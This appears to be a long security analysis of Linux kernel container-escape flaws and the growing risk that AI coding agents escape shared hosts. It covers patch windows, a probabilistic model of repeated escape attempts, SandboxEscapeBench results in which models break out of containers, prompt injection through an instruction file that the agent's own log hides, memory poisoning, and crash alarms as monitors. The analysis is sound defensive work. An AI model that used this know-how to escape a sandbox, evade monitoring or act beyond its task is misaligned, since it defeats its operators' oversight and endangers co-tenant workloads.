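XBOW, which makes an autonomous system that finds and exploits flaws, found CVE-2026-72018 in code originally written for IBM mainframes that lets virtual machines exchange data through shared memory. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-72018*, the real hardware enforces the limits of each memory region, but a software version of the device didn't check them, so it could write data outside the buffer. The fix adds the check. Newer kernels offer this software device on ordinary PCs, and Cybernews reports that XBOW's system used a 16-byte write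 to gain root access. Red Hat's security team had rated the flaw only "medium" in *Bug 2516386 (CVE-2026-72018)* (2026).

That rating is reasonable for a hardened container, which lacks the required capability. The flaw matters to operators who grant network administration rights to a container without its own user namespace, for example to let an agent configure a VPN. It reveals a lot about XBOW's system but doesn't increase the exposure of a host whose containers all lack that capability.

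CVE-2026-80521 is more serious for agent hosts. When the kernel cleaned up abandoned local sockets, it could, with unlucky timing, free part of a linked group but keep a pointer to the freed memory. Docker and Kubernetes allow local sockets by default because much ordinary software uses them. Depthfirst's exploit gives root on the host. The fix removes the pointer before the kernel frees the memory.

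The flaw first appeared in 6.10, but the maintainers copied the faulty change into the older long-term 6.1 and 6.6 series, which users had chosen for stability. OSV lists 6.1.141 to 6.1.188 as affected. An operator therefore can't assume that a kernel with an old version number contains only old, well-tested code.

### Patch windows in days

A host's patch window runs from when an attacker first knows of a flaw until the host is running the fixed kernel. Nobody reliably records when attackers learn of flaws, so the table uses the earliest public dates.

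| Flaw | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-23111 | Discovery, early 2025 | Upstream fix, 5 February 2026 | About a year |
| Copy Fail | Public exploit, 29 April | SUSE's fix, by 6 May | At most 7 |
| Copy Fail | Public exploit, 29 April | Update for an Ubuntu kernel for Azure, 27 May | 28 |
| CVE-2026-80521 | Depthfirst's kernelCTF win, 24 July | 23 September, with Ubuntu still unfixed | More than 61 |
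| CVE-2026-80521 | Upstream fix, 6 August | 23 September, with Ubuntu still unfixed | More than 48 |
| ZDI-CAN-33367 | Public exploit, 20–21 October | 24 October, with no merged fix | More than 3 |

For an Ubuntu host with an affected kernel, CVE-2026-80521 alone was open on at least 61 of the first 266 days of 2026, or 23%. It is less certain that an attacker could have used it throughout that time. Depthfirst had a working exploit from 24 July but told the kernel team only on 5 August. The fix was public from 6 August and the exploit from 22 September. Whittaker (2026), in *Ubuntu Container Escape Vulnerability Gets Public Exploit Before Kernel Patch Arrives*, found no confirmed evidence of attacks. Measured only from the exploit's public release, the window had been open for one day when that article appeared.

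The choice of start date matters even more for CVE-2026-23111. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Oliver Sieber of the security company Exodus found it in early 2025 and built an exploit that gained root and escaped the container's namespace. An operator who installed every fix within an hour of its release would still have been exposed for about a year to anyone else who knew of the flaw.

A fix doesn't reach every kernel at once. On the day the Copy Fail exploit appeared, Jan Schaumann (2026) alerted a security mailing list to the flaw and included the kernel team's notice from a week earlier. The notice listed fixes for versions 6.18, 6.19 and 7.0, but none for the older long-term versions that many servers run.

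Sometimes a working exploit is published before the patch. The Dirty Frag flaws were reported to the maintainers on 30 April under an agreement to keep them secret until patches were ready. According to The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel Dirty Frag LPE Exploit Enables Root Access Across Major Distributions* (2026), an unrelated party then published the details of one of them, and the working exploit came out before the patches. In October, Mascellino wrote in *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* (2026) that Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative had reported six flaws to public mailing lists as well as to the maintainers. One of them, ZDI-CAN-33367, is in a code path that the Dirty Frag fix had missed.

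These cases probably overstate the typical delay, because disclosures usually make news only when they are slow or broken. They also leave out the time between a fix's release and an operator rebooting into the patched kernel, which can be longer than the rest of the window.

### What AI-assisted discovery changes

Few people had studied the mainframe code where XBOW's system found its flaw. The kernel has millions of lines of little-studied code. Until recently its obscurity gave some protection because paying an expert to read it was expensive, but a model can read it cheaply. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes a flaw in the kernel's network file server that is older than Git, the system that has held the kernel's history since 2005.

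Finding usable kernel flaws also requires less experience now. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched* describes an intern at the security firm STAR Labs who found a way to become root in his first work on the Linux kernel. He had help from AI and from the firm, which finds such flaws for a living, so his case doesn't show that a beginner could have done it alone.

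AI may also shorten the time between a fix and an attack. Every upstream fix is public, and its description often explains the mistake. The description for CVE-2026-80521 gives the order of events that causes the error. Depthfirst says current models can write an exploit in one attempt, so attackers with few resources can target systems that haven't installed a published fix. The company has an interest in making this claim, and its own exploit isn't evidence for it, because Depthfirst had the exploit before there was a fix to read.

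Finding the few useful fixes among thousands has become cheaper. Sultan sorted 481 flaws for about $192, or 40 cents each. The process isn't dependable yet, since later rounds had to correct the ratings of three flaws, but an attacker could still use a similar one because they need only one correct result.

An attacker who watches the fixes also gets a head start on operators who wait for a CVE number and a high severity score before updating. The number for CVE-2026-80521 came out 20 days after the fix, and the one for CVE-2026-72018 at least 15 days after.

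### Whether the stock of flaws is shrinking

Faster discovery might eventually make shared kernels safer. Once developers have fixed a 15-year-old flaw and everyone has updated, attackers can no longer use it, and the models that find old flaws can also check new code before release. On this view, defenders began to clear a backlog of flaws in 2026, and the many fixes help anyone who installs them.

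The double discovery of CVE-2026-80521 fits this view. If separate searchers keep finding the same flaws, there may not be many left. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. If two independent searches find *a* and *b* flaws, with *m* in common, the total is roughly

*N* ≈ *a* × *b* / *m*.

Suppose one team finds 40 usable flaws and another finds 30, and 12 are the same. The estimated total is 100 flaws, of which the teams have found 58. The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. But searches tend to find the easy flaws first, and similar models may miss the same flaws, so the overlap would be too large and the estimate of what remains too low. A single shared discovery is very weak evidence of how many flaws remain.

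There is also evidence that new flaws keep appearing. CVE-2026-80521 was only about two years old, and the Dirty Frag fix left a related path open. Finding flaws doesn't reduce their number until someone fixes them. The researcher who found the 23-year-old flaw has hundreds of other possible flaws that he hasn't reported, because a person has to check each one first. An attacker with the same list could skip the harmless ones and wouldn't have to report anything. Distributions may also be slow to ship fixes. The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026) reports that in October Ubuntu and Red Hat still lacked fixes for a network flaw that Anthropic says it had exploited to run commands as root.

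The age of each newly found usable flaw would help decide between the two readings. If the old stock is running out, searchers should increasingly find recent mistakes, and repeating a search on the same kernel series with the same amount of computing should find fewer flaws each time. Headlines are a biased sample because old flaws are more newsworthy. For example, *CVE-2026-64531* (Gayathri G, 2026) described OVSwrap, a 13-year-old flaw, in August. Companies that search the kernel could publish complete results, including unsuccessful searches, and cloud providers could publish how long it takes until their hosts are running each fix. Without such data, it seems safest to expect more usable flaws for the next few years, even if the stock is shrinking.

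### Shortening the window

Live patching replaces faulty code in a running kernel. The operator loads a module with corrected versions of the affected functions, and the kernel redirects calls from each old function to the new one. It switches each process over when that process isn't partway through an old function. According to CERT/CC, SUSE issued live patches for Copy Fail along with its ordinary updates.

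Suppliers have to prepare and test a live patch for each supported kernel, so they normally cover only the more serious flaws. A fix that changes how the kernel arranges its data may be too risky to apply this way. A live patch also doesn't undo an earlier attack, so a host where someone may have used Copy Fail still needs a reboot to clear the page cache.

Since most kernel updates need a reboot, automatic reboots also shorten the window. If fixes arrive at random times and a host reboots every 30 days, a fix takes effect after 15 days on average, compared with half a day if the host reboots nightly. Frequent reboots are easier on agent hosts than on database servers, because agent sessions can end at a deadline.

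Operators can also block kernel modules before anyone finds a flaw in them. DirtyClone, another flaw from May, affected the same components as Dirty Frag and Fragnesia. Ubuntu released its first updates for DirtyClone only on 2 June, but it says hosts were already protected if they had blocked the affected modules because of either earlier flaw. An agent host needs few unusual network protocols, so its operator can load the required modules at startup and then use a kernel setting that blocks further module loading until the next reboot.

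Blocking modules doesn't help with code that is built into the kernel or that agents need. Neither Depthfirst nor Ubuntu offered a temporary workaround for the local socket flaw. An operator could have avoided most of the 48-day wait for Ubuntu by building a kernel with the upstream fix or switching to a distribution that follows upstream closely. But an operator who builds a kernel has to test it, and newer kernels bring new flaws as well as fixes. Debian 12's older kernel, for example, never contained the code that XBOW's system exploited.

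## How continuous agent loops raise the exposure

An unpatched kernel flaw does no harm until a program on the host exploits it. A web server that runs the same code all year may never reach the flawed code, but a coding agent runs new code every few seconds. If some of that new code is hostile, each run is another chance to find the flaw.

### Agents and ordinary services

"Microservices have a static profile: we know what they're doing," Zvonko Kaiser said on the panel that Superuser covered. Microservices are the small server programs that together make up many large websites. An operator can watch one for a week, list the system calls it makes and block all others. An agent's calls can't be listed in advance because they depend on what the model runs next, so its seccomp filter has to allow nearly everything an ordinary program might need. Wang and Zheng's Sandlock can change the limits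 during a run, for example by withdrawing network access once a task has finished its setup and starts running untrusted code, but somebody still has to choose that point in advance.

Zheng and colleagues compared their coding agents with other cloud software. A serverless function, a small program that a cloud provider starts on request, typically runs for 100 milliseconds to 2 seconds and does the same thing each time. The agents averaged about 6 to 11 minutes per task, depending on the model, and kept their state throughout. Their container images averaged 3.5 GB, about 70 times the size of a typical serverless function's. Much of that is presumably development software, which an attacker could also use.

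Agents are also persistent, and one in the same study ran a test command 56 times in a row. Users want this persistence when an agent is fixing a broken test, but an agent can also apply it to an exploit. If the exploit fails on an unfamiliar kernel, the agent can read the error, change the code and try again, which a fixed script can't do.

Long unsupervised runs were still rare at the start of 2026. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat. These figures cover one interactive product, and a session can contain many such stretches of work. Anthropic also notes that some multi-agent systems already worked on their own for hours.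 The host's exposure depends more on the total amount of untrusted work than on the length of any one stretch.

An agent can start doing harm at any point in a session, because it may follow malicious instructions in anything it reads. *AgentSpy* (2026), which presents a monitoring system for agents, gives an example in which someone has added a line to an instruction file that the agent loads for a certain kind of task. The line tells the agent to run a script to refresh some metadata. The script starts another program, opens files and connects to the network. The system's logs show these actions, but the agent's own record shows only one successful command, so a person who reviewed that record alone would see nothing odd.

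Many sessions also run side by side. According to *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026), coding agents commonly get a separate container for each request, so that requests don't interfere and each keeps its own state. Zheng and colleagues estimate that dozens fit on one machine. If those sessions share a kernel, an attack from any of them can threaten them all.

### A simple model of repeated attempts

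Let *q* be the chance that the host has a usable flaw, meaning one that code in the container can reach and use to escape. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt finds and exploits it, if it is there. An attempt here is one sustained effort to get out, which may take dozens of commands. If the attempts are independent, the chance that *n* of them all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the risk of an escape is

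*R* = *q* × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*).

The table uses invented values of 0.001 for *p* and 20% for *q*.

| Attempts | Share of *q* reached | Risk of escape |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 13% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 20% |

With *k* sessions on one host, the number of attempts rises from *n* to *nk*. If 50 sessions make 20 attempts each, the host faces 1,000 attempts. Assessing only one session would put the host's risk at 2% of *q* instead of 63% of *q*.

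The risk never passes *q*, because an attacker can't exploit a flaw that isn't there. Halving *p* nearly halves the risk at 10 attempts but makes almost no difference at 10,000, while the benefit of halving *q* is the same at any number of attempts: it halves the risk. So against code that can keep trying, making a flaw harder to exploit mostly delays a successful attack, and the delay is useful only if somebody removes the flaw in the meantime.

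### How *q* depends on time

Suppose usable flaws appear at random at an average rate of *λ* per year, and each stays open on the host for a time *W*. The average number open at any moment is *λW*, and the chance that none is open is *e*^(−*λW*). The host is therefore exposed for a share of the time equal to

1 − *e*^(−*λW*).

| Time each flaw stays open | 4 usable flaws a year | 12 usable flaws a year |
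|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| 7 days | 7.4% | 21% |
| 30 days | 28% | 63% |

These rates are illustrative too, though some of the patch windows recorded in 2026 were longer than 30 days.

For a short session at a random moment, the exposed share is the right value of *q*. A host that runs agents continuously for a period *T* is also exposed to flaws that appear during that time, so the chance that at least one is open at some point rises to 1 − *e*^(−*λ*(*W* + *T*)). With four flaws a year (*λ*) and a seven-day window (*W*), the chance is 7.4% for a ten-minute session, 33% for a month and 98% for a year.

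The operator should expect an open flaw at some point in a year, and the risk depends on how many escape attempts occur before the operator patches it. At 100 attempts a day, the chance of an escape through that flaw is about 50% if patching takes seven days (700 attempts) and 9.5% if it takes one day (100 attempts). Faster patching leaves the host exposed less often and gives the attacker fewer attempts at each flaw.

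### Where independence fails

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) tested the formula on repeated attempts by language models to solve mathematics problems and repeated attempts to trick models into breaking their own rules. For each problem or request, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average across all of them improved much more slowly, because a small share had an extremely low chance of success on each attempt. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same pattern mathematically. If enough problems have a *p* close to zero, the share still unsolved falls only as a power of the number of attempts.

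Kernel flaws probably differ at least as much. Suppose one usable flaw in ten has a *p* of 0.01 and the rest have a *p* of 0.00001, so that the average is still about 0.001. Ten attempts reach 1% of *q*, as before, but 1,000 attempts reach only 11%, not 63%, and even 100,000 reach only 67%. Using a single average *p* therefore overstates the effect of repetition. An operator could also mistake the slow rise in the middle of this range for evidence that the container is secure, when the remaining flaws are just harder to find.

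The attempts can also affect one another. If an agent learns from its failures, *p* rises from one attempt to the next, but learning doesn't always help that much. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019) found that runs of failures in those three fields lasted longer than chance would predict, even though performance improved. Agents can get stuck too. Fifty sessions of the same model may also all try the same few ideas, so counting them as fifty separate attackers could overstate the risk.

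The opposite error is more dangerous. Once any session has a working exploit, whoever holds it can use it on every host with the same kernel and similar settings, which raises *p* for those hosts close to 1. The model is more useful for identifying which measures matter than for forecasting an escape.

### SandboxEscapeBench

Marchand and colleagues measured something close to *p*. Their benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, has 18 tasks. Each task is a container with a planted weakness, running inside a virtual machine. Eight weaknesses are in the container's settings or runtime, six in the kernel or the way the container is separated from it, and four in Kubernetes. A security expert rated the tasks' difficulty from 1, for obvious misconfigurations that a professional could exploit in under ten minutes, to 5, for flaws that would take one or two hours.

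The agent got a shell, usually as root. It had to escape the container and read a file on the virtual machine that served as the host, without being told what the weakness was. Each model made five runs at each task. At first, a run could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Every container had a usable weakness by design, so *q* was 1 and the results are evidence only about *p*.

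OpenAI's GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. Both succeeded in every completed run at levels 1 and 2, and in 40% of runs at level 3. The paper's main text reports no success by any of the original models at levels 4 and 5, but its full results list two successes in five runs for Opus 4.5 on one level-5 kernel task. An unintended solution may explain the discrepancy, because an appendix describes Opus 4.5 solving that task through Dirty COW, another vulnerability that happened to be in the test kernel.

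The revised paper also reports 56% for Opus 4.5 as a share of runs, but that figure appears to be the share of tasks solved at least once (10 of 18). Opus 4.5 succeeded in 44 of 90 planned runs, or 49%.

The gap between those figures is small because the tasks varied so much in difficulty. If every task had a *p* of 49%, five tries would have solved about 97% of them. Instead, Opus 4.5 solved eight tasks every time, two some of the time and eight never, so trying again helped it little. Five runs can't distinguish "never" from "rarely", though, since an agent with a 10% chance per run would fail all five 59% of the time.

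Working longer on one attempt helped more. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of tokens used, so each tenfold increase added a similar number of percentage points. Many runs cost about a dollar. Marchand and colleagues caution that the trend is an average over very different weaknesses. An agent may make no progress on a particular weakness until it has used enough tokens, so a failure on a small token budget doesn't show that the container is safe.

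Telling the two leading models which weakness to look for also helped them get out much sooner on small budgets. On larger budgets, the hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on the hard tasks but barely changed GPT-5's. An attacker who plants instructions for an agent can include the same kind of hint.

Within two months the results were out of date. Claude Mythos Preview, with up to 100 million tokens per run, escaped in 76 of 90 runs and solved every task at least once. It succeeded in 87% of runs at level 5 but only 30% at level 4, so the expert's difficulty ranking poorly predicted this model's success. Its token budget was 40 times Opus 4.5's, which explains part of the jump. But Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 had the larger budget too, and they succeeded in only 64–68% of runs and never at level 4. Help Net Security's March 2026 article *Breaking out* says that models didn't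 solve the kernel exploits, which is no longer true.

In the long runs, all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures ended with an unresponsive sandbox, as did 47% to 65% of the other three models' failures. The agents had broken their environment while trying to exploit it, typically early in the run, so most of the extra budget in those runs was useless.

### From planted flaws to real ones

The benchmark doesn't measure how often agents escape in practice. A well-configured container on a patched kernel has none of these 18 weaknesses. Marchand and colleagues also told the agents to escape, and nobody was watching for an attack or trying to stop it. But their agents had no web search or long-term memory, and a better-equipped agent might escape more often.

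All the weaknesses were public, most with published exploits that a model could have seen in training. Kernel flaws appear harder to exploit when no ready exploit is available. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) tested three coding agents on 45 tasks based on 40 known flaws in Linux and Windows. The agents could often trigger a flaw and crash the kernel, but had trouble turning the crash into the control an attacker needs.

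By contrast, Anthropic says that Mythos Preview, working on its own, produced exploits that give an ordinary Linux user full control of the machine. In Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, the company's researchers describe nearly a dozen cases in which the model combined two to four flaws into a working kernel exploit. Understanding AI also reports that 1,000 runs in another of Anthropic's examples cost $20,000 in computing, or $20 each. At that price, many criminals could afford the 1,000 attempts in the first table.

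An agent that can find new flaws changes *q* as well as *p*. An attacker who relies on other people's discoveries can use a flaw only once it becomes known, but an agent that finds its own could use any reachable flaw from the day a developer adds it to the kernel. This makes *W* years instead of days. Copy Fail, for example, was in the kernel for almost a decade. On a shared kernel, *q* would then be close to 1 however fast the operator patched, leaving the operator to rely on a low *p*. Only measures that put kernel code out of the agent's reach, or add another boundary behind the kernel, would still lower *q*.

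### If most agents never try

Most agents spend their time on the user's task, so *n* may be zero on most hosts on most days. There is some evidence for this. After several incidents in which its models had reached outside systems during tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts from its tests and training. An automated scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The search found only the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about.

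Four in 481 million is a very low rate, but it doesn't measure escape attempts, because a search for internet access could miss an attempt on the local kernel. An earlier search by Anthropic had also missed the transcripts that contained the fourth incident. Agents take harmless but unrequested actions much more often, as in the measurement that Rashidi cites, so it is risky to assume that an agent will do only what the user requested.

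Human supervision also lowers *n* if the person recognises an attempt and stops it. Anthropic estimates that a person is involved in some way in 73% of agent actions taken through its API. The share is 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, where a reviewer would have the most to check. New Claude Code users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

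An average rate can also understate the risk because attempts may come in bursts. Suppose one session in 100,000 tries to escape. A host with 1,000 sessions a day would then see an attempt about every 100 days, and even a fairly high *p* would lead to little damage. But if an attacker plants instructions in a popular package, thousands of sessions may read them on the same afternoon. The attacker would probably time this for just after a new exploit became available, so *n*, *p* and *q* would all rise together.

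### What a fresh sandbox erases

Many operators give each task a new sandbox and destroy it afterwards. *AgentSpy*, for instance, starts every run from the same unchanged disk image. Hema Bontha of NVIDIA described the ideal to the Superuser panel as a "short-lived deploy-execute-kill loop" that leaves nothing behind for the next agent.

Resets lower *p* for attacks that build on earlier work, but they don't lower *n* by themselves. If attempts are independent, 100 sessions with 10 attempts each carry the same risk as one session with 1,000. How much resets help depends on the flaw. In SandboxEscapeBench, successful runs at one task all used a similar number of tokens, which suggests that the agent needed a certain amount of work to escape. A session limit below that amount would have stopped most of those escapes. At another task, successful runs varied widely in length, so an attacker could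 get around a session limit by starting more sessions.

Replacing the container does not erase everything the agent can learn from. If the agent loop runs outside the sandbox, the model's context still contains each failed attempt. Notes in the project directory and any long-term memory that the product gives the agent also survive. Bontha called the memory problem the "sleeping agent", because something planted in memory can influence a later session. A full reset has to clear the model's context and memory along with the files, which may annoy users who wanted the agent to remember their project.

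A program altered through Copy Fail stays altered in the host's shared page cache even when a new container replaces the old one, and the next session may run it. Replacing the guest in a microVM, by contrast, discards the guest's page cache.

Frequent resets are slow with large images. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, starting the container and the agent took between 31% and 48% of the total task time, mostly because the system had to adjust file ownership throughout the image. That delay is acceptable between tasks but too long before every command. A microVM that boots from a prepared image would make resets faster.

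### When a crash gives the attacker away

A kernel attack that crashes the host can end the attacker's attempts. This reduces the number of attempts, *n*, most for an attacker who would otherwise make thousands.

Suppose each attempt has a chance *c* of crashing the host, and the operator stops all the suspect code at the first crash. The attacker now has to succeed before causing one. However many attempts the code would have made, the risk can't exceed

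*q* × *p* / (*p* + *c*).

If *p* is 0.001 and *c* is 0.01, the limit is about 9% of *q*. Without the alarm, 1,000 attempts would have reached 63% of *q*. A crash alarm can therefore keep a persistent attacker's chance of success well below *q*, which making the exploit slightly harder can't do.

It works only if someone notices the crash and treats it as an attack. Of the 75 crashes Marchand and colleagues identified in the long runs, 18 took down the host virtual machine. The other 57 broke only the container or the software managing it, which an operator could easily mistake for a failed job. If only a quarter of the crashes in the example set off the alarm, the limit rises from 9% to 29% of *q*.

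Skilled attackers also cause fewer crashes for each success. Mythos Preview escaped 76 times and broke its sandbox 14 times, so on known weaknesses an alarm would usually have come too late. The odds favour the defender on kernel flaws where the coding agents caused crashes but rarely gained control. In Dinaburg's test, the attack on Firecracker ended in a host crash. But an attack through a logic error such as Copy Fail needn't crash anything, so for such flaws *c* is close to zero and the limit goes back up to *q*.
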